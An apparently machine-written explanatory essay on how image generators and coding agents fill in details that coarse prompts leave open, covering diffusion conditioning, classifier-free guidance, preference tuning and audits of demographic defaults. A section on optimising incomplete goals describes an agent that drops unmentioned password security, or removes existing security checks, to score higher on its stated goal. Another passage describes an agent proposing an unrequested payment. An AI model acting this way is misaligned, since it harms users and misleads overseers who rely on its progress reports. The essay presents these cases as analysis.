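# Who decides the details when people give AI systems only a coarse specification

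## What a coarse specification fixes and what it leaves open

A coarse specification is an instruction that fixes some features of the result but that many different results would satisfy. People used such instructions long before computers, as when a patron told a painter where each figure should stand or a client told a builder how many rooms to include. People now also give them to generative AI systems, which learn from large collections of pictures, text or code and produce new examples on request. An image generator turns a caption, sometimes with a sketch or a layout, into a finished picture. A coding agent takes a sentence or two, writes the software and runs it. The requester, the person who gives the instruction and receives the result, supplies very little detail but gets back a complete picture or program.

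Even instructions that look complete leave many details open. In *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, Mitsui (2026) notes that a request for a function that computes the volume of a sphere does not specify what a negative radius means, and that a request for the smallest number in a list does not specify whether the program may reorder the list while finding it. Mitsui does not consider these omissions faults in the request, because a requirement that answered every such question would already be the program.

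### Specifications as sets of results

One way to make this exact is to treat a specification as a set of constraints, and its meaning as the set of results that satisfy them. Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, do so for images, code and sound alike. Let M be the space of possible outputs, for instance all valid images or all valid programs. A constraint c is a test that an output either passes (1) or fails (0). The meaning of a task T is then

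D(T) = { y in M : c(y) = 1 for every c in C_exp and C_imp }

where C_exp holds the constraints that the requester states and C_imp those that the requester expects without stating them. Nobody asks for a doctor with one head, but a picture with a two-headed doctor is a failure all the same. Research on software uses the same idea with less room for the unspoken. *SpecRL* (2026) treats a program's specification as the set of behaviours it admits, and *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) treats the rules by which computers exchange messages as a set of permitted runs, from which each working implementation picks. In that second scheme a "fork" is a point where the text permits two or more next steps, and a "gap" is a point where it provides none, so that the implementer has to invent one.

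An open detail is a feature of the result that the specification does not settle, so two results can differ on it and still meet every stated constraint. A fill-in is the value a system gives to an open detail in one result. A default is the fill-in a system produces most often when nobody asks for anything else, so identifying one requires looking at many results. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) gives the standard example of the prompt "a doctor", which may repeatedly produce a man in a white coat. Being male is a fill-in in any one of those pictures, and it is a default if most of them show men. The paper's term, "attribute hallucination", covers any attribute that the prompt does not imply. That seems too broad, because a realistic picture of a doctor has to show some clothing, and almost every such picture would therefore contain a hallucination.

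*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) suggests finding the details a specification leaves open by giving it to two engineers, or to two language models, and comparing what the resulting programs visibly do. Where the programs differ, the specification left something open. Agreement is weaker evidence that the specification settled a detail, because two runs of one model may agree only because the model has a strong default. In one measurement that Mitsui reports, on programming tasks with deliberately planted ambiguities, pairs of programs from the same model behaved differently on 28 percent of inputs, and pairs from different models on 57 percent.

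### Underspecified, ambiguous, contradictory and mistaken requests

An underspecified request has a clear meaning but lacks information needed to settle the result, while an ambiguous request has two or more meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example of a speaker with three sisters who announces a visit to "one of my sisters". Listeners understand the sentence but don't know which city the speaker is going to. The word "bat", by contrast, is ambiguous because it can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment.

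Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, distinguish underspecified requests from ambiguous ones by the stage at which the problem arises. A reader first parses a request into variables, constraints and a target, and then solves for the target. In their example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the question is how many she has now. The reader can parse this as y = x₀ − x₁ with x₁ = 1, but cannot solve it because x₀ is missing. Ambiguity arises earlier, during parsing, when one sentence yields several different problems. An underspecified request picks out one set with many members, while an ambiguous request leaves the reader with several candidate sets.

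No result can satisfy a contradictory request. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a collection of programming tasks for testing coding agents, discarded one task because its written interface called for an "Element" while the test that graded it passed in a "Document". A mistaken request can be satisfied, but only by results the requester doesn't want, as when somebody types "patient on the left" and means the right. Following such a request faithfully makes the result worse, so a mistaken request should not be treated as an underspecified one.

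Writers do not agree on these labels. *Is the Elephant Flying?* (2022), an early study of image generators, treated underspecification as a kind of ambiguity. Its examples included both "doctor talking to a nurse", which leaves both genders open, and "a picture of cricket", which could mean an insect or a game. The distinction matters in practice. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* that a careful reader can find the competing readings of an ambiguous request in its words, but nothing in the wording signals a missing value, so a model can make an unstated assumption and answer confidently. Software tests do not reliably expose such assumptions. Mitsui put one open question in each of 40 programming tasks and had three models write tests from the requirements. Of the 600 resulting test suites, 42.7 percent contained no test that could distinguish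 between the two possible answers.

Underspecification also depends on what other information the system has. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) defines it relative to context, so the same words can be underspecified in one setting and sufficient in another. A request for a login page leaves much less open in a company where every product already uses the same login service.

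### A layout and a brief

The discussion from here on uses two examples. The first is an image layout with three rectangles on a blank canvas, labelled "doctor", "patient" and "window", and the caption "A doctor sits beside a patient and explains a blood test result, with daylight coming through the window behind them." The second is a brief to a coding agent, "add sign-in to my app".

The layout fixes the position and size of the two people and the window. The caption fixes the occasion, the posture and the daylight. Nearly everything else is open. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026), which studies what image generators supply when a prompt leaves details out, lists gender, age, ethnicity, hair colour, clothing colour, background and viewpoint among these details. Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction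 Tasks*, add visual style, lighting, the implied lens, the part of the world where the scene takes place, and objects that an action requires but the words omit, such as a seat for someone who is sitting. Some of these choices carry meaning. Film-makers shoot from a low angle to make a figure look powerful, so the height of the imaginary camera can change how much authority the doctor seems to have.

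The brief is shorter and leaves more open. It doesn't settle whether users sign in with an email address and password or with an account they already hold elsewhere, what happens when a user forgets the password, how the app treats people who used it before it had accounts, or where and in what form it stores credentials. *ICAE-Bench* (2026), a test in which agents build whole projects from scratch, notes that missing requirements in such projects can affect the architecture, the public interfaces, the outside code the program depends on, and its behaviour in unusual cases. An existing app already settles some of these choices, though the requester may not know which ones.

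The open details of both examples fall into three rough groups.

| | Layout with caption | "Add sign-in to my app" |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody cares | Folds of the curtain, grain of the floor | Names of internal variables, order of columns in the user table |
| The requester cares | Photograph or drawing, mood, whether both faces show | Sign-in methods, look of the page, monthly cost of an outside service |
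| Other people are affected | Gender and ethnicity of doctor and patient, how ill or helpless the patient looks | How the app stores passwords, what data it collects, whether blind users can sign in |

Wagner and colleagues divide the requester's own concerns more finely. A requester may have a definite result in mind and rely on shared knowledge to convey it. They may instead have a latent preference, which they notice only when they see a result they don't want. Or they may delegate the decision and accept whatever a competent worker thinks best, which still rules out incompetent choices. All three differ from true indifference, where any variation is acceptable.

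Their scheme sorts details only by the speaker's preferences, so it has no place for the table's last row. The app's owner may not care how it stores passwords, but its users will be harmed if a thief copies them. Hutchinson and colleagues describe a corresponding harm in images. When a prompt leaves a detail out, a model is likely to revert to correlations in its training data, and the resulting stereotypes can offend and misrepresent people who never wrote a prompt. A further question is whether the requester's wishes are the right standard at all. The groups also overlap, and "nobody cares" is a guess that can be wrong. For example, the order of a list doesn't matter until another part of the program relies on it.

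### Counting the open part

By a rough count, the person specifies far less of the image than the system fills in. Each of the three boxes in the layout needs four coordinates, and 10 bits per coordinate distinguish 1,024 positions along an edge of the canvas, so the boxes take 120 bits. The 20-word caption adds roughly 200 bits, at about 10 bits a word, if each word is treated as a pick from a thousand equally likely words. The labels add under 3 bits, since the caption already contains all three words and only their assignment to boxes is new, which is one of six arrangements. The total is about 320 bits. An image file of 200 kilobytes holds 1.6 million bits, 5,000 times as many.

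Wagner and colleagues give a reason to take the smaller number seriously. They model a request as a chain that runs from a picture in the requester's mind to a task, a description, and an output. The data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, implies that no later step in such a chain can add information about its beginning. The finished picture can therefore contain at most about 320 bits of information about what this particular requester had in mind. If the requester also likes the rest of the picture, that is because requesters resemble one another and the system's guesses suit most of them.

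The larger number needs more caution because it depends on the file format, and many of the bits record texture that no viewer would miss. Pixel values are also correlated, so the file contains far fewer independent choices than bits.

Bits also don't measure importance. In the layout, the first bit of a coordinate determines which half of the canvas an edge falls in, while the tenth moves it by about a thousandth of the width. The doctor's gender takes one bit if a man and a woman are equally likely, while the grain of the floor takes thousands. A strong default makes the mismatch worse. If a generator draws a man nine times in ten, the doctor's gender carries less than half a bit because it is so easy to predict. The more entrenched the stereotype, the smaller the choice appears by this measure. In the sign-in brief, one bit determines whether the app scrambles its users' passwords or keeps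 them in readable form.

### Candidates for who decides

The requester is the obvious candidate, having left the detail open and then accepted the result. The developer, which trains the model and sets its general behaviour, is another. Developers' instructions are sometimes published. The paper on the image generator *Lens* (2026) prints those for a prompt rewriter, a second model that expands the requester's words before the generator receives them. The rewriter may add "reasonable visual details" that make the picture concrete and coherent, but not important new objects. An operator, a firm that builds a product on somebody else's model, can also add its own instructions. For example, a service for hospital brochures might append "bright and friendly" to every caption.

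Things other than people can also determine the details. The training data make some details far more likely than others. Changing the random seed, a number that starts the random part of the computation, produces a different picture from the same prompt. A system that plans its own work makes further choices as it works. For each action an agent proposes, She and colleagues check whether the request or its context supports the choice of tool, the values passed to it and the interpretation of the request. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to "handle" a request, and the agent proposes to pay overdue tickets. Paying is one way to handle them, but nothing the user wrote supports it over the alternatives.

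More than one of these answers can be true of the same detail. For example, several things explain why the generator that draws a doctor as a man nine times in ten drew a man in this picture. The training data account for the nine-in-ten rate, and the seed accounts for this picture being one of the nine. The developer could also have chosen other data or written a different rewriting instruction, the operator could have added a line, and the requester could have typed one more word. Changing any one of these, with the rest held fixed, could have changed the result. A seed or a data set can cause a detail to be filled in a certain way, but only a person or an organisation can be asked to justify it. "Who decides" therefore combines the question of what caused the detail with the question of who had the power to change it.

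The same vagueness causes less trouble between people, because the setting supplies the missing constraint. An order for filet mignon does not mention cooking, but the customer expects it cooked in a restaurant and raw at a butcher's, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes. An illustrator or a builder knows many such conventions, and often knows the client as well. Huang, Shamir and colleagues (2026) write in *HANDMADE* that a few strokes can indicate a car body to a human collaborator but are not enough for current 3D object generators. Their system therefore has users label each part of a rough sketch, so that the strokes specify placement and proportion and the words specify identity and material.

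AI systems absorb many conventions from their training data, but they often don't know which ones apply to a particular requester. Huang (2025), in *Who won the last elections?*, asked a language model, Llama 3.3, "When did we become a unified country?", and it took "we" to be the United States. A human stranger might have made the same guess but could also have asked, as some AI systems can. An illustrator who calls to ask how old the doctor in a picture should be gets an answer and also lets the client know that the brief left the age open. A finished picture shows a doctor of a particular age, but nothing in it marks which details the client ordered and which the generator supplied.

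## How a system fills in what it was not told

If a caption doesn't give a doctor's age and the picture shows a man of about fifty, the system chose that age by habit, by optimisation, or by a mixture of the two. Image generators and language models work mostly by habit, filling in missing details with whatever usually accompanied similar words in their training data. A system that searches for the best way to reach a goal works by optimisation, choosing the details that best serve that goal.

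### Sampling from learned habits

Most image generators are diffusion models. To train one, developers add random noise to captioned pictures and adjust a neural network until it can predict the noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step until a clean picture remains.

The caption "a doctor" doesn't specify whether a noisy training picture shows a man or a woman. Over many training pictures, the network makes the smallest errors if its predictions follow the proportions among pictures with similar captions. A perfectly trained model would therefore sample from p(result | specification), the probability of each picture given the request, and would copy the data's proportions on everything the request leaves open. If 70 percent of the training pictures captioned "a doctor" showed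 men, about 70 percent of the pictures it generated for that prompt would too. The random seed sets the starting noise. Many samplers add no randomness after that, so the same seed, prompt and settings produce the same picture.

Language models write by picking one word or word fragment at a time from a list of probabilities, and each pick becomes part of the context for the next. If a coding agent asked to "add sign-in to my app" writes a line that loads a password library, it becomes more likely to write code for emailing reset links and less likely to write code for signing in through an outside account. One early choice can settle many later details, even though nobody chose the combination.

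Habit also adds things that were not in the request. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound*, the source of the example of the doctor in a white coat, also covers added objects, such as a rider on "a horse", and added relations, such as a leash between "a man and a dog". In the hospital layout, the generator might hang a stethoscope round the doctor's neck or put the doctor's hand on the patient's arm.

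### Boxes, sketches and depth maps

Conditioning means giving the model an input, such as a caption, that its output should match. Two methods from 2023 extended this to drawings and layouts without retraining the whole generator, and they are still clear examples of what a layout can and can't control.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *GLIGEN*, worked mainly with labelled rectangles like those in the hospital layout. GLIGEN turns each rectangle into a list of numbers that combines its label with the coordinates of two opposite corners. It then inserts new layers into the existing network, whose original weights stay frozen. Each new layer makes the update

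v ← v + β · tanh(γ) · A(v, boxes)

where v is the network's internal description of the picture, A is what the new layer computes from that description and the boxes, γ is a learned number that starts at zero, and β is a switch. Since γ starts at zero, the new layers change nothing at first. Their influence grows in training because the network can predict the noise more easily when it has the objects' positions. A user can also set β to 1 for the first half of the steps and to 0 for the rest. The pictures then still follow the boxes accurately, while the original model does all the finishing according to its own habits.

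Zhang, Rao and Agrawala (2023), in *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, handled inputs that cover the whole canvas: scribbles, edge drawings, body poses, and depth maps, which record how far each point is from the camera. Their method, ControlNet, locks the original network and trains a copy of part of it to read the drawing. For one block of the network, the combined output is

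y = F(x) + Z₂( F′( x + Z₁(c) ) )

where F is the locked block, F′ its trainable copy, x the block's usual input and c the drawing. Z₁ and Z₂ are connections whose weights start at zero, so that the copy can't damage the original at the start of training. The researchers also blanked out half of the captions during training, which pushed the copy to recognise objects from their shapes. When a user supplies an ambiguous outline and a prompt that names no object, the model still draws something definite. ControlNet remains in use as a point of comparison, for example in *ScribbleEdit* (2026), which tests it beside a newer model that takes text and images together.

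Neither kind of input fixes who is in the picture, what things are made of, or the mood. The reason is that many different scenes produce the same layout. A marble bust and a living face of the same shape have the same depth map. For an open detail a, Bayes' rule gives

p(a | caption, layout) ∝ p(a | caption) · p(layout | a, caption)

where ∝ means "proportional to". If male and female doctors are equally likely to fill a rectangle of this size and position, the last factor is the same for both and cancels, and the doctor's gender follows the caption alone. The cancellation need not be exact. A taller rectangle for the doctor than for the patient could make a man somewhat more likely, because height and gender go together in the training pictures. A requester who thought only about composition would then have influenced the doctor's gender by accident.

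Control over geometry is also imperfect. Zhang and colleagues generated pictures from maps that mark which object occupies each region, then had a recognition program recover the maps from the pictures. The average overlap with the original maps was 0.35, where 1 is a perfect match, although the program reached only 0.58 on real photographs. Adding a layout can also weaken other instructions, so a detail that the requester specified can become open. GLIGEN tends to leave out parts of the caption, which *ReGround* (2024) traces to GLIGEN's added layers.

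### How guidance sharpens a tendency

Pictures sampled directly from the learned distribution often look poor and follow the caption loosely. Most image generators therefore use classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. They trained one network on pictures labelled by class, such as a breed of dog, and withheld the label on a random share of examples. Generators that work from text use captions in place of class labels. At each step of generation the program computes both predictions and exaggerates the difference:

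prediction = without caption + w · (with caption − without caption)

A weight w of 1 gives ordinary sampling, and larger weights push the picture further towards whatever distinguishes pictures with this caption from pictures in general. (Ho and Salimans count from zero, so their weight of 1 is 2 here.) In idealised form, the effect on an open detail a under a caption c is

p(a | c) ∝ p(a) · p(c | a)^w

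Suppose that men and women are equally common in pictures overall, and that the caption "a doctor" is nine times as likely to accompany a picture of a man as a picture of a woman. At a guidance weight of w = 1, the odds are 9 to 1, and 90 percent of the doctors are men. At w = 2, the odds are 81 to 1, and 98.8 percent are men. Raising the weight nearly eliminates women from the output, even though the training data and the prompt stay the same.

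Increasing w strengthens only the association between the caption and the detail. It doesn't change p(a), how common the detail is in pictures overall, so two equally strong defaults can respond quite differently to the same increase in w.

| Men : women in all pictures | How much likelier the caption is with a man | Men at w = 1 | Men at w = 2 | Men at w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 : 50 | 9 times | 90% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
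| 90 : 10 | Equally likely | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 90 : 10 | One ninth as likely | 50% | 10% | 1.2% |

In the last row, an even split becomes a strong default toward women because the caption's association with women had only been offsetting a general surplus of men.

Real samplers only approximate this arithmetic. The formula treats all pictures of men as fitting the caption equally well, which they don't. Guided sampling also doesn't produce the sharpened distribution, even for whole pictures. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) showed this for two common samplers in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*. In *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, Jiang and Ma (2026) derived that a sampler without added randomness instead produces the sharpened distribution multiplied by a correction. When w is above 1, the correction makes a picture less likely the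 more the predictions with and without the caption differed along the path that led to it.

The departure from the formula matters for details that have no strong tendency. If a caption has nothing to do with whether a dog faces left or right, the formula keeps an even split even at any weight. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, tested such details, including the direction a subject faces and the colour of a flower. They chose prompts whose pictures split almost evenly without guidance, and reused the same 512 starting noises at each guidance strength. As the strength rose, one option took a growing share, though the other never disappeared. The option that grew was the one that appeared when they removed the coarse structure from the starting noise. Guidance can therefore create a default for a detail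 that neither the caption nor the data settled.

Developers accept this drawback because the pictures look better. Galashov, Pokle and colleagues (2025) note in *Learn to Guide Your Diffusion Model* that a large fixed weight can markedly improve how images look but often matches the true distribution less well. A developer or operator who sets the weight for image quality also affects how much the details the prompt leaves open will vary.

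### How preference training tilts the choice

Developers also tune models on human judgements. In the usual procedure, people compare outputs for the same request, and a separate network called a reward model learns to predict a score, r, for how much people would like an output. The developers then adjust the generator to maximise

average r − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the generator's distribution before tuning and π its distribution afterwards. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two have moved apart, and β is the price of moving. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best distribution by setting the derivative for each output's probability to zero. The result is log π = log π_ref + r/β plus a constant, or

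π ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β)

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a way to train towards this distribution directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

Suppose an untuned generator draws the hospital room in warm light 60 percent of the time and in cold light 40 percent, and that warm pictures score one point higher. Tuning with β = 0.5 multiplies the odds of warm light by exp(2), about 7.4, which raises them from 1.5 to about 11 and makes the split roughly 92 to 8. With β = 0.25, the split would be almost 99 to 1. This can happen even if no rater had a view about hospital lighting, as long as raters chose the warm picture in more of the comparisons.

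Image reward models seem to score pictures partly on how the people in them look. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) edited photographs of faces to varying degrees and checked which edits went with higher scores. The results suggest that models trained on human preferences give attractive faces higher scores, although some edits may score well only because the editing tool performs them more cleanly. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) optimised individual pictures to score higher on two such models, and pictures of diverse people converged on White subjects. This shows the direction in which the scores push images, but not how far a generator would move under preference training, where a penalty on departing from the reference model, π_ref, limits the change.

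In theory, tuning should not change any detail that doesn't affect the score. If a coding model earns one point for passing a test and nothing for failing, two sign-in designs that both pass should appear in the same ratio as before. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this fails when the network can't represent the ideal distribution exactly. With a small β, training then favours the distribution that passes most often among those the network can represent, and this tends to cover a narrow set of answers. The paper's prediction is qualitative, but it is a plausible reason why even details that nobody scored can become defaults.

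### Prompt rewriting

When a service uses a prompt rewriter, the generator receives only the expanded version of the request. From the hospital caption a rewriter might produce a paragraph about a doctor in her fifties with grey hair, a teenage patient and pale green walls. To the generator these are instructions like any others. The overall distribution becomes

p(result | request) = Σ p(result | rewritten prompt) · p(rewritten prompt | request)

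where the sum runs over all the prompts the rewriter might produce. Each factor has its own habits, one learned from pictures and the other from text. If the rewriter makes the doctor a woman half the time and the generator complies, half the doctors are women whatever the proportions in the picture data. A developer can change that rate with one sentence in the rewriter's instructions, and needs no retraining to do it.

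Rewriting can also hide how much the original caption left open. If a service rewrites a caption about a doctor once, making her a grey-haired woman in her fifties, and then generates four pictures from the result, all four will probably show such a woman. A requester who compares the pictures to see which details vary would wrongly conclude that the original caption had settled the doctor's age. The comparison works only if the service rewrites the original caption separately for each picture.

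Even without a rewriter, text that the requester didn't write can affect how a generator fills in details. Qwen-Image, a generator from the Chinese company Alibaba, wraps each prompt in a fixed template before a language model encodes it. The closing part of the template is formatting that describes nothing in the picture. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, took the encoded closing part from one prompt and attached it to another. The main object stayed the same, but small details that the prompt had left open changed. They also replaced the encoded closing part with an average over 100 prompts and generated pictures for 40 others. The median similarity to the normal picture was 0.99, where 1 means identical by the measure they used, but a few pictures changed substantially.

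### Where in the network an open detail settles

In a typical diffusion model, cross-attention layers let each image patch use information from the prompt's words, and self-attention layers let patches use information from one another. Earlier research had traced requested features mainly to cross-attention. Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, asked whether cross-attention also handles features the prompt didn't request.

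Researchers gave an image generator prompts such as "a photo of a person", recorded the activity of every layer at every step, and used a separate classifier to label each finished picture, for example as showing a man or a woman. For each layer and step, they then trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier that predicts the label from the recorded activity. If the probe predicts well, that layer contains information about how the detail will turn out. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older generator that researchers still use widely, probes did clearly better after self-attention layers than after cross-attention layers, and best near the middle of the network.

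Zaleska and colleagues explain this by noting that the prompt has no word for gender, so cross-attention has no information about gender to pass on. In their account, the starting noise contains scattered hints, perhaps of a hairstyle in one place and lipstick in another, and self-attention spreads them until the patches are consistent with one person. A successful probe doesn't prove this, because a layer can contain information that it played no part in producing.

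Intervening on the layers is a better test. The researchers turned each probe into a direction, such as from "man" to "woman", and added a multiple of it to the activity of two to four self-attention layers. They began at the fifteenth step because the probes are less accurate before then. They picked the target for each batch of pictures at random with equal chances, so the even split they aimed for came from outside the model. They measured the remaining bias as the distance between the target proportions and the actual ones, where zero is a perfect match.

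| Distance from the target proportions | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Steering by Zaleska and colleagues | 0.087 | 0.133 | 0.266 |
| DiffLens, a rival steering method | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.401 |

For two genders with an even target, a distance of 0.564 means a split of about 90 to 10, and 0.087 means about 56 to 44. DiffLens came closer to the target than the new method on gender and age, and two other methods came closer on race, with distances of 0.175 and 0.198. But the new method keeps pictures closer to their prompts than all three do.

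The comparison between layer types is more relevant to where the choice is made. Steering after self-attention reduced the gender distance to 0.085, while steering the same blocks after cross-attention left it at 0.365. Self-attention also did better on age and race. When the layers were retrained instead, self-attention was the better target for gender, but cross-attention was better for age and race. The evidence therefore supports self-attention as the most effective place to change an implicit choice during generation, but it doesn't show that those layers alone determine the choice. Steering also works in newer networks such as FLUX, where steering ten layers toward women raised their share from 61 to 98 percent, and steering toward men raised theirs from 39 to 95 percent.

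### Optimising an incomplete goal

A planner compares possible actions and takes the one that best serves a stated goal, rather than filling in what usually accompanies a request. A coding agent behaves partly like this when it tries several versions of a program and keeps the one that passes the most tests. Anything the goal leaves out has no weight in the comparison, and if it competes with the goal for time, money or space, giving it up serves the goal better. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares specifying a goal to writing a contract, since people who write contracts also can't turn everything they intend into enforceable terms.

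*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this mathematically. A person cares about L attributes of the world, and their utility rises with each. Resources are limited, so no attribute can keep growing without eventually reducing others, and each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives the machine a goal that includes only some of the attributes and rises with each of those. The machine then optimises this goal as far as the constraints allow.

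Their first theorem is that if the process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. Otherwise, the machine could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one in the goal. That would improve the score, so the state would not be final.

For example, suppose a developer has nine units of effort to divide among three parts of the sign-in feature. Let a be the effort on making it work reliably, b on how the page looks and c on storing passwords safely, and let the owner's utility be √a + √b + √c. An even split gives 3 × √3, or 5.20. If the owner's brief mentions only reliability and looks, the developer maximises √a + √b, puts 4.5 units into each and leaves c at zero. The owner's utility is then 2 × √4.5, or 4.24. The developer's score on the stated goal is also 4.24, up from 3.46 under the even split, so a progress report based on that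 goal would show an improvement.

The loss in this example is limited because effort can't fall below zero. The paper's second theorem shows that the loss can be arbitrarily large if, for every level of utility u, the set of achievable states with utility of at least u is compact (closed and bounded). Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Under this condition, for any u, however low, any incomplete goal of this kind and any omitted attribute, full optimisation eventually brings utility down to u or lower if the attribute's floor is low enough. Conversely, if the set isn't compact for some u, there is an incomplete goal that a machine can optimise fully without this guaranteed loss.

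If each square root is replaced with 1 − e^(−x), utility falls faster the further a value drops below zero. A negative c could mean that the agent removes security checks the app already had and uses the freed resources elsewhere. The even split now gives a utility of 2.85. When the goal leaves out c, utility is 1.98 if the floor on c is 0, −4.4 if it is −2, and −145 if it is −5. Each time the floor is lowered, the agent's score on its stated goal rises slightly.

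These results depend on assumptions that many tasks don't meet. Each attribute must compete with the others for resources. The folds of a curtain don't compete with the doctor's face, so leaving them out of a goal does no harm. The system must also keep optimising the same goal until it can improve no further. In an example from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, a system that recommends online content starts from a reasonable state and optimises two of the four things its designers value. True utility rises at first, then levels off and falls. A system that stops early can therefore do good with an incomplete goal.

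The paper's remedies relax the assumptions. One forbids the agent from changing omitted attributes. If one unit of effort is already protecting passwords and the agent may not touch it, the agent spends four units on each of the others and the owner gets 5.00, most of the way back to 5.20. But the agent has to know which unmentioned things to leave alone. Another remedy lets the person revise the goal at intervals as the neglected attributes become more pressing. Combining the two can reach the best achievable state, provided the person keeps choosing the right attributes to trade off.

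### Why the two routes fail differently

When a system fills in a missing detail by habit, it picks a typical value. This fails when the requester's situation is unusual, or when the typical value is itself bad, as with a stereotype or an outdated way of storing passwords. When a system fills in the detail by optimising for a goal, it picks whatever value frees the most resources for that goal, which can be one that no competent person would choose and that hardly appears in the training data. Better imitation of good examples helps with details filled in by habit, since most of what people leave unsaid is ordinary. The failures caused by optimisation get worse if the system optimises more strongly for the same goal.

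The output of a generator that works by habit usually varies somewhat, so comparing results exposes many of the details that the request left open. For example, a requester who makes twenty pictures with different seeds can see that the doctor's age was not specified. But twenty runs of a good planner with the same goal may all neglect password storage in the same way, and comparing them would not reveal the omission.

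In practice the routes mix, as the preference-training formula π ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β) shows. When β is large, the model stays close to its original habits. As β approaches zero, it produces only the outputs with the highest reward. Suppose a coding model scrambles passwords before storing them 95 percent of the time and stores them readably 5 percent of the time, and that developers reward it only for short programs, which gives the readable version an advantage of one point. The readable version's share rises to 28 percent at β = 0.5 and to 89 percent at β = 0.2. The good habit the model learned from other people's code protects the app's users under weak optimisation, but stops protecting them when the developer optimises more strongly.

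## Defaults in generated images and text

A default is what a particular system produces most often for a given prompt and settings. It is distinct from an average, the majority case in the world and a norm. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) audited the January 2026 versions of two commercial image generators and found women in 61.5 percent of all the pictures, but the two generators had opposite defaults. Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image drew women 93.7 percent of the time, while OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 drew men 70.6 percent of the time.

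A default can also differ from the real-world majority. About 92 percent of hair stylists in the United States are women, but Gupta and Brown (2026) found in *Newer Is Not Fairer* that SDXL, a 2023 version of the open image generator Stable Diffusion, drew women in only 31 percent of its pictures of hair stylists. Such measurements don't settle what a picture ought to show, so people who agree that a generator draws men nine times in ten can still disagree about whether it should.

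### How to measure a default

An auditor measures a default by running the same prompt many times, labelling the detail it leaves open in each result, and comparing the share of each label with a stated reference. Balestri gave two image generators, Gemini and GPT, four prompts that mention no gender, age or ethnicity ("a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic"). Each generator ran each prompt 400 times at its default settings, and face-analysis software labelled the 3,200 pictures. The software classed over 95 percent of the people from each generator as white and estimated their mean age at 26.5 for Gemini and 31.7 for GPT.

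Wording mattered a great deal for one of the two, GPT, which drew men 99.2 percent of the time for "a human being" but women 72.5 percent of the time for "someone". An auditor who tried only one of these phrases would have reported a male or a female default depending on which one they chose.

The margin of error also depends on the number of samples. For a share near one half, it is about 5 percentage points either way with 400 pictures, 10 with 100, and 31 with 10. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) made only ten pictures per job and model. Like larger audits, it found mostly men as chief executives and developers, mostly women as nurses and hairdressers, and light skin in most jobs. Its figure for any one job in any one model is much less certain than this broad pattern.

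Findings about a default can depend on whether people or software rate the images. Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, tested 27 generators with prompts that named an ethnicity or nationality, a sex and a job, such as doctor, but never mentioned looks. Software scored the faces for attractiveness, and 550 people rated a sample. For all 23 generators with enough rated pictures, people found the faces more attractive than photographs of real people, by 0.34 to 2.06 points on a seven-point scale. The software did not score faces from three recent commercial systems as more attractive than the photographs. Successive versions of Midjourney, a popular commercial generator, moved closer to photographs in the software's scores but further away in the human ratings, so an auditor who trusted the software would conclude that the default towards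 attractive faces is fading.

### What to compare a default with

Suppose an image generator draws the doctor in the hospital layout as a man 70 percent of the time. If men and women should appear equally often, that is 20 percentage points too high. If it should match the country's doctors, 60 percent of whom are men, it is 10 points too high. If the picture is for a maternity clinic where four in five doctors are women, it is 50 points too high. The 70 percent figure alone is not enough to decide which comparison to use.

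Each reference reflects a different aim. Someone who chooses equal shares usually wants to avoid pictures that teach viewers that only certain people can be doctors. Someone who chooses workforce statistics wants pictures to be accurate about the present, and the clinic wants its brochure to look like the clinic. Choosing among these aims is a value judgement, and an audit that reports only "bias" relies on that judgement without stating it.

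Gupta and Brown generated 8,000 pictures of people in 20 jobs with four versions of Stable Diffusion, and 76.4 percent showed men. They compared the results with both an even gender split and the US workforce. The 20 jobs average about 50 percent women in the workforce, so the choice of reference makes no difference for the total. It makes a large difference for individual jobs, as shown by the results for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the newest version tested.

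| Job | Women in the pictures | Women in the US workforce | Against an even split | Against the workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 2% | 9% | 48 points too few | 7 points too few |
| Teacher | 55% | 74% | 5 points too many | 19 points too few |
| Social worker | 55% | 82% | 5 points too many | 27 points too few |

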